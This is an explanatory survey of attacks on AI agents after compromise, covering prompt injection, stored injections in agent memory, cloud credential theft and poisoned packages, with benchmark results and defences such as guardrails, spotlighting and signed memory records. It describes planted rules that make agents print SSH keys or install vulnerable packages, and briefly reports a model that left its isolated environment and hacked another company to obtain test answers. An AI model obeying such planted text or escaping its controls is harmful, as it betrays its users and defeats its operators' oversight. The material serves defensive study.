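# What attackers can do after compromising an AI agent: persistence, cloud credentials and poisoned artifacts

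## What it means for an attacker to control an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, adds that an agent keeps state as it works and causes side effects outside the model. While a chatbot's answer goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, an agent edits files, sends requests and runs programs itself, so anyone who can steer the model can also steer those actions.

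Much of the research on agent security examines how an attacker gains control of an agent. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that most studies overlook the later stages of an attack. These stages matter because a few minutes of control can have lasting effects. An attacker can alter the memory and files that the agent will load again, take the cloud credentials that its machine can request, or put harmful content into what the agent produces for other people and programs.

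### Harness, tools and sessions

A language model takes in text and returns text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including building the text the model reads (the context), running tools and storing state. A tool is a function that the model can request by writing a structured message. The harness parses the message, runs the function and adds the result to the context.

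*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes this loop for agents that operate a web browser. The agent observes a page, reasons about the next step, performs an action such as clicking a button, receives the new state of the page, and repeats this until the task is finished. Its tools typically open an address, extract a page's content, type into a field and submit a form. A coding agent runs the same loop with tools for reading and editing files, and usually with a shell, a command line through which it can start any program on the machine.

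A session is one run of an agent. When it ends, the harness discards the conversation history, and the next session starts with a fresh context. Persistent state is anything that survives a session and can affect a later one, such as saved memories, workspace files and settings.

Many operators run an agent's tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can access. Brodt and colleagues count sandboxing among the few defences that prevent harm by design instead of only making it less likely. However, they rate it poorly for usability and setup effort, since its limits block some legitimate work as well as attacks.

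### Direct and indirect prompt injection

An agent's context mixes the operator's instructions, the user's request and tool output. Language models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions.

In direct prompt injection, which Brodt and colleagues date to September 2022, the attacker is the user and types malicious instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, which followed in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker puts the instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for an agent to read them. One poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it, so the attacker's effort does not grow with the number of victims. Researchers have also hidden instructions in images and audio.

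The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program runs user input as database commands. Brodt and colleagues think the analogy has misled people in some ways. SQL injection usually affects one database and works the same way every time, whereas prompt injection can reach anything the application's permissions and tools allow, and the same text may work on one run and fail on the next. The analogy also leads people to expect that a sufficiently accurate filter will solve the problem, which Brodt and colleagues doubt.

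A model may not act on text that an attacker gets into its context, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Brodt and colleagues therefore distinguish injection, which is complete once the text is in the context, from jailbreaking, which overcomes a refusal. But they note that injection may be enough if the attacker requests something the model would do under benign conditions. Writing a note, reading a stored file and publishing a package are all ordinary work for a coding agent, so an attacker who wants only those things may never meet a refusal.

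### Instruction-level and code-level control

An attacker has instruction-level control when they influence what the model decides but can act only through the agent's tools. They have code-level control when their own code runs on the agent's machine, regardless of what the model decides.

Which defences still work depends on the kind of control the attacker has. With instruction-level control, every harmful step passes through the model and then through the harness. The model may refuse or misread the instruction, and the harness can log the tool call, block it or ask a person to approve it. Better model training helps in this case. With code-level control, the attacker's program runs with the permissions of its account and doesn't go through the model, so the model's refusals can't stop it. The remaining limits are the operating system, the sandbox, the network rules and the permissions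 attached to any credentials the program can reach.

If an agent's only tool fetches web pages, injected text can change which page it fetches next and what it tells its user. It can also make the agent leak information by including it in a requested address, which whoever runs the server can see. Brodt and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's three preconditions for this kind of theft: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate externally. A fetch tool provides the first and third, so the damage depends on what else the agent can access. On a cloud machine, that may include internal addresses such as the metadata service, which returns the machine's configuration and temporary credentials. The attacker still lacks code-level control, because nothing the model writes is executed. Gaining it would require a separate bug in the browser or the harness.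 Brodt and colleagues exclude such bugs because memory-corruption exploits do not start with a prompt.

Instruction-level control covers everything the harness will do at the model's request, including actions that use data the model never receives. Mudryi and colleagues examined Browser Use, an open-source browsing agent that can also fill in forms, and demonstrated prompt injection, a way around its domain restrictions, and credential theft. Browser Use has a feature meant to keep passwords away from the model provider. The model receives only a placeholder name, and the agent software swaps in the real value just before it carries out an action. An attacker can therefore steal a password the model never receives by getting the model to choose the wrong destination, where the software will supply the real value.

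If an agent has a shell, an attacker can go from instruction-level to code-level control with one tool call. When the model runs a command at the attacker's request, the control is still instruction-level, because the attacker needs the model again for the next command. It becomes code-level once a command starts an attacker's program that keeps running by itself. This happened in two of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected. In October 2024 a researcher's web page led Claude's computer-use agent to run code, and in August 2025 another page did the same to Devin, a coding agent. In both cases, conventional malware then set up the remote connection and persistent access, and the language model served only as the way in.

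An attacker can also gain code-level control without persuading the model to do anything. Coding agents install packages and run test suites, and either may contain an attacker's code. That code can run even when the model faithfully follows its user's request, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop it. Truong-Le and colleagues count the two routes separately, recording two attacks when one artifact carries both an instruction for the model to follow and code for the machine to execute.

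Conversely, attackers with code-level control often gain instruction-level control too, because a program that can edit the files an agent reads can write instructions there. How much they gain depends on where the harness runs. If the tools run in a sandbox and the harness runs elsewhere, code in the sandbox can change what the agent reads from its workspace but cannot rewrite the harness.

### What comes after the foothold

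Security testers use "post-exploitation" for the phase after an attacker gains a foothold, meaning some working access inside the target. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as expanding the compromise to reach more machines, higher privileges and protected assets. For an agent, either level of control is a foothold, and post-exploitation is whatever the attacker does with it.

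MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, provides the common vocabulary for this phase. It sorts techniques under 15 tactics. A tactic is an attacker's goal, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Running malicious code is one of these tactics, called execution, and corresponds to code-level control. Three other tactics cover most of what an attacker can do with a compromised agent.

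MITRE ATT&CK defines persistence as techniques for keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. For an agent, the interruption that matters most is the end of a session, so persistence means that an attacker's influence survives the session in which it began. This differs a little from classic persistence, because a sentence planted in an agent's memory may change what the agent does next week without giving the attacker any connection to the machine.

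Credential access means stealing credentials such as account names and passwords. According to MITRE ATT&CK, legitimate credentials give attackers access to other systems and make the intruder harder to detect. On a cloud machine, credentials are often temporary keys that software requests when it needs them. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials* lists the metadata service as one place where attackers collect credentials.

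Lateral movement means using access to one system to gain access to another. Most of the techniques that MITRE ATT&CK groups under it involve remote logins or stolen tokens, but one is tainting shared content, for example by adding malicious code to files in an internal code repository. Poisoned artifacts therefore fit under lateral movement. An artifact is anything an agent produces that another person, program or agent will use, such as code, a package or a report.

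MITRE's companion catalogue for AI systems, MITRE ATLAS (2026), still fits agents unevenly. It restates all three tactics, but its general description of persistence uses poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples, which is a different problem from an altered notes file. Some individual techniques fit agents better. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions planted in an agent's memory, and MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to settings, which outlast a single agent and affect every other agent that shares them. Under lateral movement, ATLAS notes that agents commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts, which explains much of the interest in them as targets.

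### Two published lifecycles

ATT&CK's tactics come in no fixed order. Two groups have proposed sequences for attacks on agents, and the sequences divide the same events differently.

Brodt and colleagues call prompts that behave like malware "promptware" and describe a seven-stage kill chain for it (a security term for the steps of an attack, any of which a defender might break). The attacker gains initial access through prompt injection, then escalates privileges by jailbreaking the model, which makes it willing to use abilities it already has. The third stage is reconnaissance, in which the injected prompt gets the model to list the available files, tools and other agents. In conventional attacks, reconnaissance comes before the break-in. The fourth stage is persistence, and the fifth is command and control, in which the compromised application keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.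 Command and control requires both persistence and an application that reads untrusted content from the internet. The last two stages are lateral movement and actions on objective, the theft or damage that the attacker wanted. Brodt and colleagues note that attackers may skip or merge stages, or carry out several at once.

Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack on an agent into six stages. An attacker inserts malicious content, an agent encounters and selects it, the model interprets it as an instruction or as evidence, and the content triggers an action. Persistence and propagation may follow. The sixth stage is the defender's work of detection, containment and recovery.

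| Event | Seven-stage kill chain | Six-stage lifecycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker places content where an agent may find it | Initial access | Insertion |
| Agent retrieves the content | Initial access | Exposure and selection |
| Model treats the content as an instruction | Privilege escalation, if there is a refusal to overcome | Interpretation and planning |
| Injected prompt probes for tools and data | Reconnaissance | No separate stage |
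| Agent carries out the harmful action | Actions on objective | Activation and action |
| Influence survives or spreads | Persistence, command and control, lateral movement | Persistence and propagation |
| Operator finds and removes the compromise | No stage | Detection, containment and recovery |

The kill chain divides the steps after initial access more finely, so it is the better guide to post-exploitation. Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026) quotes the defensive advice drawn from it, which is to assume that initial access will occur and break the chain at a later step. The six-stage version divides the early steps more finely and makes explicit that insertion and activation can happen far apart in time and in different components. Reading its stages as a straight line is slightly misleading, because a poisoned memory at the end of one session is the inserted content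 at the start of the next.

Brodt and colleagues also tested their chain against 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In their table, 13 of these reached four stages and nine reached five, a total of 22 (their abstract has "at least twenty-one"). None reached six. They interpret the dates as steady growth in the number of stages, but the evidence for this looks weaker than they suggest. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 (58%) in 2024 and 15 of 21 (71%) in 2025–2026, so the clear jump depends on three early cases. The researchers also picked the sample for prominence, and it consists largely of demonstrations by other researchers.

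The number of stages is also a poor measure of an attack's severity. The attack on Claude's computer-use agent counts as only three stages, yet it ended with malware running on the machine. Brodt and colleagues classify code execution as an end point, under "actions on objective", but note that it may start a new, conventional kill chain. Their persistence column also includes attacks that don't outlast a session, such as Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that persisted only within the session where it began.

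### Attackers' own agents, and agents with no attacker

Attackers also use their own AI agents as hacking tools. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. Someone broke into an internet-facing notebook server, took cloud credentials from it and copied an internal database in about 69 minutes, by the report's timeline. Clark infers from the recorded commands that a language model chose the later steps. The commands included a stray planning comment and a query for a table that he could not match to the application the query seemed to expect. In controlled tests, Liu and colleagues found that the best of six systems, GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness, completed 31.7% of post-exploitation tasks. OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-5.5.

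An agent can also break into a system without an attacker directing it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, appears to be an example. An essay excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Essays Tagged "Lawfare"* describes what seems to be the same event: a model left its developers' isolated environment, reached the open internet and hacked into another company to steal the answers. By that account, the model was completing its assigned task, but in a way that went against its controllers' intentions.

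### A coding agent as a running example

A hypothetical company gives a coding agent its own virtual machine at a cloud provider. The agent maintains a small library that other teams' software depends on. It has a shell, a tool for fetching web pages, and a file where it keeps notes, such as which tests fail even when the code is correct. The harness loads these notes into the context at the start of every session. The machine's role (a cloud identity with a set of permissions) can read one storage bucket where the company keeps test data. When the tests pass, the agent publishes a new version of the library to the company's internal package registry, and the other teams' builds download it automatically.

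Suppose the agent looks up an error message and fetches a page that an attacker has prepared, and the model follows the instructions on it. The attacker now has instruction-level control and, as long as the model complies, can have the agent add a line to its notes, read a file from the bucket or change a function in the library. If the model also downloads and starts a program, the attacker has code-level control. That program can request the role's credentials, edit the notes and alter the package without any further decision by the model.

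An hour later the session ends and the harness discards the conversation. The line in the notes is still there, the copied credentials work until they expire, and other teams have started installing the new version of the library.

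## How planted text outlives a session

The line that an attacker's web page adds to the coding agent's notes is a stored prompt injection. It enters in one session and changes what the agent does in a later one. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into four stages.

Injection happens when the attacker's text enters a session through something the agent reads. Persistence happens when the agent saves that text somewhere that outlasts the session. The agent may instead save a summary or other derived version, as long as it retains the attacker's influence. Incorporation happens when a later session loads the saved text into the model's context, and activation happens when the model then does what the attacker wanted.

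In the running example, the agent fetches the page while looking up an error message (injection) and adds the line to its notes (persistence). The next morning the harness loads the notes (incorporation), and the model follows the line while it edits the library (activation).

The attacker only injects the text, and the agent then saves it and later loads it as part of its normal operation. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who can't edit the agent's memory directly, can't force the harness to load anything and doesn't know what the user will ask for next.

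A poisoned note affects the model in a later session only if the harness loads it into the context.

### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

The name comes from stored cross-site scripting, an old web vulnerability. An attacker posts a script where a website expects ordinary text, such as a comment. The site saves the comment, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page. In both attacks, the harm can occur long after the attacker has left, and the victim may never have seen the original content.

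The comparison fails at the last step, much as the one with SQL injection did. A browser runs a stored script every time, whereas a model may not act on stored text. In one set of tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, acted on planted text only 12.6% of the time after the text had reached its context. (A hook, which is a command the harness runs automatically at a set event, is closer to a stored script because it runs whatever the model decides.)

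Web developers usually encode saved text so that browsers display it instead of running it. That fix doesn't work for language models either, because a model has no separate display mode and is exposed to the text as soon as it reads it.

### Success rates at each stage

Xie and colleagues measure each stage as a share of the attempts that got through the one before. The write rate is the share of all attempts that left planted content in persistent state. The incorporation rate is the share of those writes that a later session loaded, and the activation rate is the share of loaded content that produced the attacker's result. Multiplied together, they give the share of all attempts that worked:

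end-to-end success = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate

The researchers measured these rates with a benchmark of 486 cases in e-commerce, travel and finance. The test agent resembles OpenClaw, an open-source agent with persistent memory, and has 14 tools in each domain, including email, file management and memory operations. Each test starts in a fresh sandbox, where the agent receives an adversarial request and may save something from it. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation but keep the state of the sandbox, and start a new session with an innocent request. They ran every case three times on five models, none of them a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

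The attacks succeeded in 41.9% of attempts on average. The three domains gave similar results (40.0% to 45.0%), but the models did not. The lowest figure was 7.5%, for Llama-3.1-8B in travel, and the highest was 73.6%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance. The e-commerce results show where each model resisted:

| Model (e-commerce) | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | End-to-end success |
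| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

For GLM-5.1, the formula gives 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.000, or about 34.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gives 0.963 × 0.744 × 0.396, or 28.4%. The totals are close, but the attacks mostly failed at different stages. GLM-5.1 usually didn't save the planted content, but acted on it every time it was loaded. Llama-3.1-8B saved almost all of it, but acted on less than half of what it loaded.

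This difference matters a lot if the attacker has code-level control. A program that edits the memory itself skips the write stage, so GLM-5.1's reluctance to save would no longer help. If the other rates stayed the same, the attack would succeed about 93% of the time against GLM-5.1 and 29% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. (This assumes that the content GLM-5.1 declined to save would have worked as well as the content it saved.)

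Across all models and domains, the average rates are 77.4% for writing, 86.3% for incorporation and 64.6% for activation. Their product is 43.2%, higher than the actual average total of 41.9%, because the models that saved least tended to act most reliably on what they had saved.

Attempts also failed for different reasons at each stage. Explicit refusals caused 71.3% of the write failures. At incorporation, 79.4% of the failures were luck, because the agent never searched its memory. At activation, the most common cause (52.7%) was that the model kept to the criteria it already had. *Bad Memory* (2026), a set of experiments on agents' own files, found that models may refuse an instruction but still leave it in those files for later sessions.

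### Always-loaded and retrieved memory

Whether a later session loads planted text depends mostly on where the text is stored. A harness loads some persistent state, such as the coding agent's notes, at the start of every session. It loads other state only when the agent searches its memory or opens a file. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the incorporation rate was 100% for always-loaded channels and averaged about 50% for channels that depended on retrieval. If write and activation rates were equal, an attack would therefore be about twice as likely to work in the next session if the text were in an always-loaded file than if the agent had to retrieve it.

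Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Planted false facts succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, planted actions in 35.5% and planted preferences in 6.8%. A false fact, such as a wrong delivery address for a supplier, gives the model nothing to refuse. An action has to change how the model uses its tools, and a preference has to displace the criteria it would otherwise use to choose. The most effective planted text may therefore not look like an instruction.

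The 6.8% for preferences probably doesn't hold for every agent. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. When an agent had saved a planted rule about which option to prefer, it ranked the attacker's option first in 53% of later sessions. This figure is higher partly because it leaves out the cases in which the agent never saved the rule.

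The main study by Wang and colleagues also favored the attacker, because the user's own task told the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got a second chance if it hadn't saved the rule the first time. Under these conditions, agents retained rules from external content in 75% to 92% of cases and followed 59% to 76% of the retained rules. But a smaller test with Claude Haiku 5.5 allowed only one exposure. An image on a shopping page told the agent to remember to rank the worst-scoring product first, and the agent did so in 40% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

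These attacks can be hard to notice from the outside. In 55.7% of the main study's cases where the attacker's rule was retained, the agent followed it, finished the user's task and showed no looping, contradiction or other odd behaviour.

### Why time favours the attacker

An ordinary prompt injection can only work in the session where the agent reads it, but a stored one can work in any session until someone removes it. If planted text had a 10% chance of activating in each session, it would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of activating at least once in ten sessions.

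This calculation assumes that sessions are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of success in the next. In practice, some planted text works better than other text. In the extreme case, one planted note in ten works every time and the other nine never work. The average chance of success per session is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success over ten sessions is also 10%, so waiting doesn't help the attacker.

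In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) provide data on which case is closer to reality. They planted one piece of text in a tool result, then had an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna carry out a series of further tasks, each in its own session. They repeated this with five memory systems. In the hardest setting, the agent's memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, and each series averaged 22 tasks. The last column below shows what independence would predict for a series with 21 sessions after the injection.

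| Memory system | Success per later session | Success in at least one later session | Prediction if sessions were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memora | 5.3% | 45.2% | 68% |
| A-MEM | 4.7% | 31.5% | 63% |
| Mem0 | 2.6% | 21.8% | 42% |
| Graphiti | 1.5% | 12.9% | 28% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker was roughly seven to eight times as likely to succeed over a whole series as in a single session. But the measured figures are only about half to two-thirds of the prediction, which suggests that successes cluster in some series while the planted text never works in others. The prediction is also a little too high because the series ranged from 5 to 60 tasks, and short ones give the attacker fewer chances.

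The influence of planted text also tends to fade. When *MemoryDojo* tested agents with no earlier conversations, the attack success rate fell with distance from the injection in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta's core memory supplies the same content to every session. This fits the advantage of always-loaded memory that Xie and colleagues measured. But existing memories seem to have protected Letta from the start, since the attack success rate dropped to zero when the agent already had 50 conversations behind it. The researchers suggest that existing memories affect what reaches the core memory.

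Wang and colleagues saw a smaller decline over a shorter period. After four unrelated sessions, the share of retained preference rules that Claude Code followed fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. With each model, nine attacks that would have worked immediately failed after the four sessions, while three others worked only after those sessions.

Planted text can also produce copies of itself in memory. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the record of that session may become a new memory entry, which a later session may retrieve. *MemoryDojo* recorded such copies in all five memory systems, usually retrieved together with the original. Several matching entries may make the instruction look like an established practice, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

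The operator also gets more chances to find and delete the text as sessions pass. If the operator had a 5% chance of doing so in each session of the invented example, the attacker's chance of success over ten sessions would fall from 65% to about 55%.

### Poisoning retrieved memory

Many agents store too many memories to load them all, so the harness loads only a few for each request. It converts each memory into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the harness embeds it too and loads the memories with the closest embeddings. An attacker therefore needs the agent to save the planted text, and that text must then rank among the closest few for a request the attacker can't see in advance.

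Early research assumed that the planted text had already been saved. In *AgentPoison* (2024), an attacker writes records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base, and the agent retrieves them when a user's request contains a chosen trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, with poisoned records making up less than 0.1% of the store. Those figures describe what happens after a break-in, because an attacker who can write to the store already has considerable access.

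In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker didn't need such access to a widely used product. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how untrusted content could make the ChatGPT app for macOS save lasting instructions to its memory. From then on, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer they received. This continued in new conversations, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

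MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), requires only a user account. The attacker sends queries that lead the agent to save harmful reasoning as a record of its own work. If several users share one memory, the agent may later retrieve that record when another user sends a similar query. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the attack from spreading to others.

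*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack on agents that learn from their own successes. Such an agent saves each completed task with the steps it took, then retrieves the most similar examples when it starts a new task. The attacker plants fake successes that include unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step. Srivastava and He tested the attack on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a store of 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. Twelve ordinary queries retrieved 48 records, and 23 of these (47.9%) were poisoned, although only 9% of the store was. The agent searched both by shared words and by embedding and kept the results of both searches, so a poisoned record needed to rank highly in only one of them.

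The MemoryGraft result is weaker than it looks. Srivastava and He measured whether the agent retrieved the planted text, but not whether it then acted on it. In *MemoryDojo*, an agent that retrieved unoptimised planted text acted on it only about a quarter of the time in four memory systems, and less often in the fifth. MemoryGraft also assumes that the agent runs code from the documents it reads, and uses that code to build the poisoned store. An attacker who can make an agent run code could do much worse than plant examples.

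In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assume only that the attacker can publish web pages and that the agent visits them. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. One was a sliding window, which keeps recent text and drops the oldest when it is full. Ordinary injected text eventually dropped out of the window, but the Zombie Agents text made the agent keep returning to the attacker's page, where it picked up a fresh copy. The text was still in the window in every one of more than 20 later rounds. This kind of persistence requires the agent to be able to reach the page, so blocking the page's address should end it.

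The other was a searchable store of 3,000 entries. Yang and colleagues phrased the planted text to match many common topics, so that unrelated requests would retrieve it. The agent saved about 240 copies, and a search that returned 50 entries included about 23 of them. This took 300 rounds of visits to malicious pages. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that so many rounds are unrealistic and that a memory system that removes duplicates would defeat the attack. Their objection is sound for the searchable store but not for the sliding window, where three rounds were enough.

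Torres and colleagues instead propose GhostWriter, in which the attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation and never interacts with the agent directly. They tried 16 scenarios against five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, partly because many of these systems save everything that arrives, and the average activation rate was about 60%. GhostWriter requires the least from the attacker of the research attacks here, because anyone can send an email.

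| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| *AgentPoison* | Write to the memory or knowledge base, and have a trigger appear in a later request |
| SpAIware | Get untrusted content into a ChatGPT conversation |
| MINJA | Send queries to an agent whose users share a memory |
| MemoryGraft | Supply a document containing code that the agent will run |
| Zombie Agents | Publish web pages that the agent visits, hundreds of times in the searchable-store test |
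| GhostWriter | Send an email or calendar invitation |

### What filters and memory design can stop

A guardrail is a separate model that labels text as malicious or safe. Xie and colleagues ran four open-source guardrails in the session where the planted text first appeared and again in the later session where it came back. The later test covered only attacks in which the agent had saved the text and loaded it again.

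PIGuard did best, flagging 14.8% of the attacks at injection and 36.2% at activation. Prompt-Guard-86M flagged 3.7% at injection and 15.3% at activation. Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 3.7% at injection and 0.4% at activation, and Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M flagged none at injection and 0.4% at activation.

Even PIGuard therefore missed about 85% of the attacks at injection and 64% at activation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to guardrails treating each interaction in isolation. Many of the misses may have a simpler explanation. A false claim about a supplier contains no command and looks the same as a true one, so a classifier that sees only the text has little basis for flagging it. The four guardrails date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

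Another approach is to tell the model to distrust outside content. In *Zombie Agents*, three defences of this kind lowered attack success by only 10 to 15 percentage points, leaving it above 60%. One of them, spotlighting, puts marks around untrusted text and tells the model never to obey anything between them. However, the researchers' prompt marked the current web page but not the retrieved memory. The test therefore shows that spotlighting fails when it treats memory as trusted, but gives little evidence about how well it works when memory is marked too.

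Memory systems that rewrite what they save filter out some attacks. In *Zombie Agents*, attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its raw history, but only about 3% to 15% of the time when it saved reflections or distilled lessons. Similarly, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts before saving, retained planted text in 61% of the *MemoryDojo* runs, compared with about 98% for the other four systems. But this protection depends partly on how the attacker phrases the text. When the researchers had another model revise the text for each memory system, Mem0's retention rose to 77%, and the share of series in which the attack worked at least once rose from 15% to 40%.

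Torres and colleagues screen memories both before the agent saves them and after it retrieves them. Under their strictest policy, one model scores each memory on criteria such as its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it gives instructions or only information. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. The team reports that this sharply reduces GhostWriter's success while leaving the agent nearly as useful. Source is probably the most valuable of these signals because a stranger who emails the agent can choose what the message says but can't easily change where it came from.

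Srivastava and He propose a cryptographic version of the same idea, which they haven't tested. The agent would sign each record of a task it had completed successfully and ignore any record without a valid signature. This would stop an outsider from adding records to the store. It wouldn't stop GhostWriter or MINJA, in which the agent writes the poisoned record itself, if the agent also signed that record.

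## Whether models obey instructions planted in their own files

Filters and signed records matter less if the model ignores planted instructions, so one optimistic argument is that better models will solve the problem. The argument has three premises: a capable model recognises instructions an attacker has planted in its files, it refuses to follow those it recognises, and its refusal ends the compromise.

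Experiments so far partly support this argument. Strong models reject blatant instructions fairly reliably but often follow ones that look like ordinary project rules. Even when a model refuses, it may leave the planted text where the next session will load it.

### Recognising a planted instruction

*Bad Memory* tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a workspace built for a fictional software engineer. The researchers added an attacker's rule to one of the workspace files, gave the agent an ordinary task and checked whether it followed the rule. The tests therefore cover only what happens once the attacker's rule is in the file. It could get there through a malicious package, as in a Cisco demonstration against Claude Code, or in a rules file the user copied from a stranger.

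The researchers tried three goals, each with a rule in a different file:

- For credential theft, the rule told the agent to add code to every new program that would print the user's private SSH key, which is used to log in to other machines. The rule presented this as part of a licence audit. It was in an auto-loaded file, which the harness puts into the context at the start of every session.
- For the vulnerable package, the rule told the agent to install an old version of PyYAML, a Python package, that has known security flaws. It was in a file of coding preferences.
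- For brand promotion, the rule told the agent to recommend one brand of credit card whenever the user asked about money. It was in a file of general behaviour rules.

The auto-loaded file contains an instruction to open the last two files, but the agent sees them only if it decides to open them. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in a single session, with ten trials per cell.

| Model | Harness | Credential theft | Vulnerable package | Brand promotion | Mean |
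| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% | 60.0% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the stronger model from each company, never wrote the code that prints the key, but Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable package in nine of ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. The package instruction is harder to recognize as an attack than code that prints a private key, because projects often require a particular version of a package. A model has to know that the version has flaws and connect that to the instruction. Opus 4.7 had the relevant knowledge but usually didn't apply it. In the one trial where it declined to install the package, it pointed out the flaws and chose a safer way to read the files.

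The two companies' models responded differently to the planted credit card rule. GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time, while Opus 4.7 never did. Another file in the workspace told the agent to stay neutral between brands, and both Claude models mentioned the contradiction when they rejected the rule. Without that file, the planted rule would have looked much more like a real preference, and the Claude models might have done worse.

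GPT-5.2 has the lowest mean but isn't necessarily the safest model. It scored 0% for the vulnerable package because it never ran the installation, even though it treated the instruction as legitimate. In one example, it copied the instruction into the auto-loaded file, where every later session would see it, and left the installation to the user. Without the vulnerable package column, the means are 35% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for GPT-5.5. The newer model still does worse, entirely because of its credit card result.

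*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that better models help. It tests 328 cases in which an attacker's content enters an agent's memory, tools or other persistent state and a later, innocent task triggers it. With Claude Code as the harness, the attacks succeeded in 54.3% of cases with MiniMax M2.5, 53.4% with Kimi K2.6, 24.7% with Haiku 4.5, 2.8% with Opus 4.7 and 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching from MiniMax M2.5 to Sonnet 4.6 therefore reduced the success rate by a factor of about 40.

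However, the same tests show that a model's resistance depends on its harness. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, succeeded 16.9% of the time in Claude Code but 4.0% in Codex. The low rates for the best Claude models are compatible with *Bad Memory*'s results, because most *HarnessSafe* cases require the attacker's content to get through several stages before it can do harm. *Bad Memory* skipped those stages by planting the text directly.

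*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested poisoned files in code repositories and found that the user's request also affected the outcome. Attacks succeeded most often, and agents warned users least often, when the task was to run the tests. Of the agent and model combinations tested, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, and Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable.

### When recognition doesn't protect the result

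A model can call a file malicious and still produce the result the attacker wanted, so the second premise, that a model will refuse an attack it recognises, does not always hold.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted auto-loaded files that discouraged defensive checks in code, such as checking that an index lies within a list. In a mild version, they presented omitting such checks as good engineering practice, and in a forceful version, they insisted on it. They then gave agents 36 programming tasks in C and C++, with and without the planted files, and ran security tests on the resulting code. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

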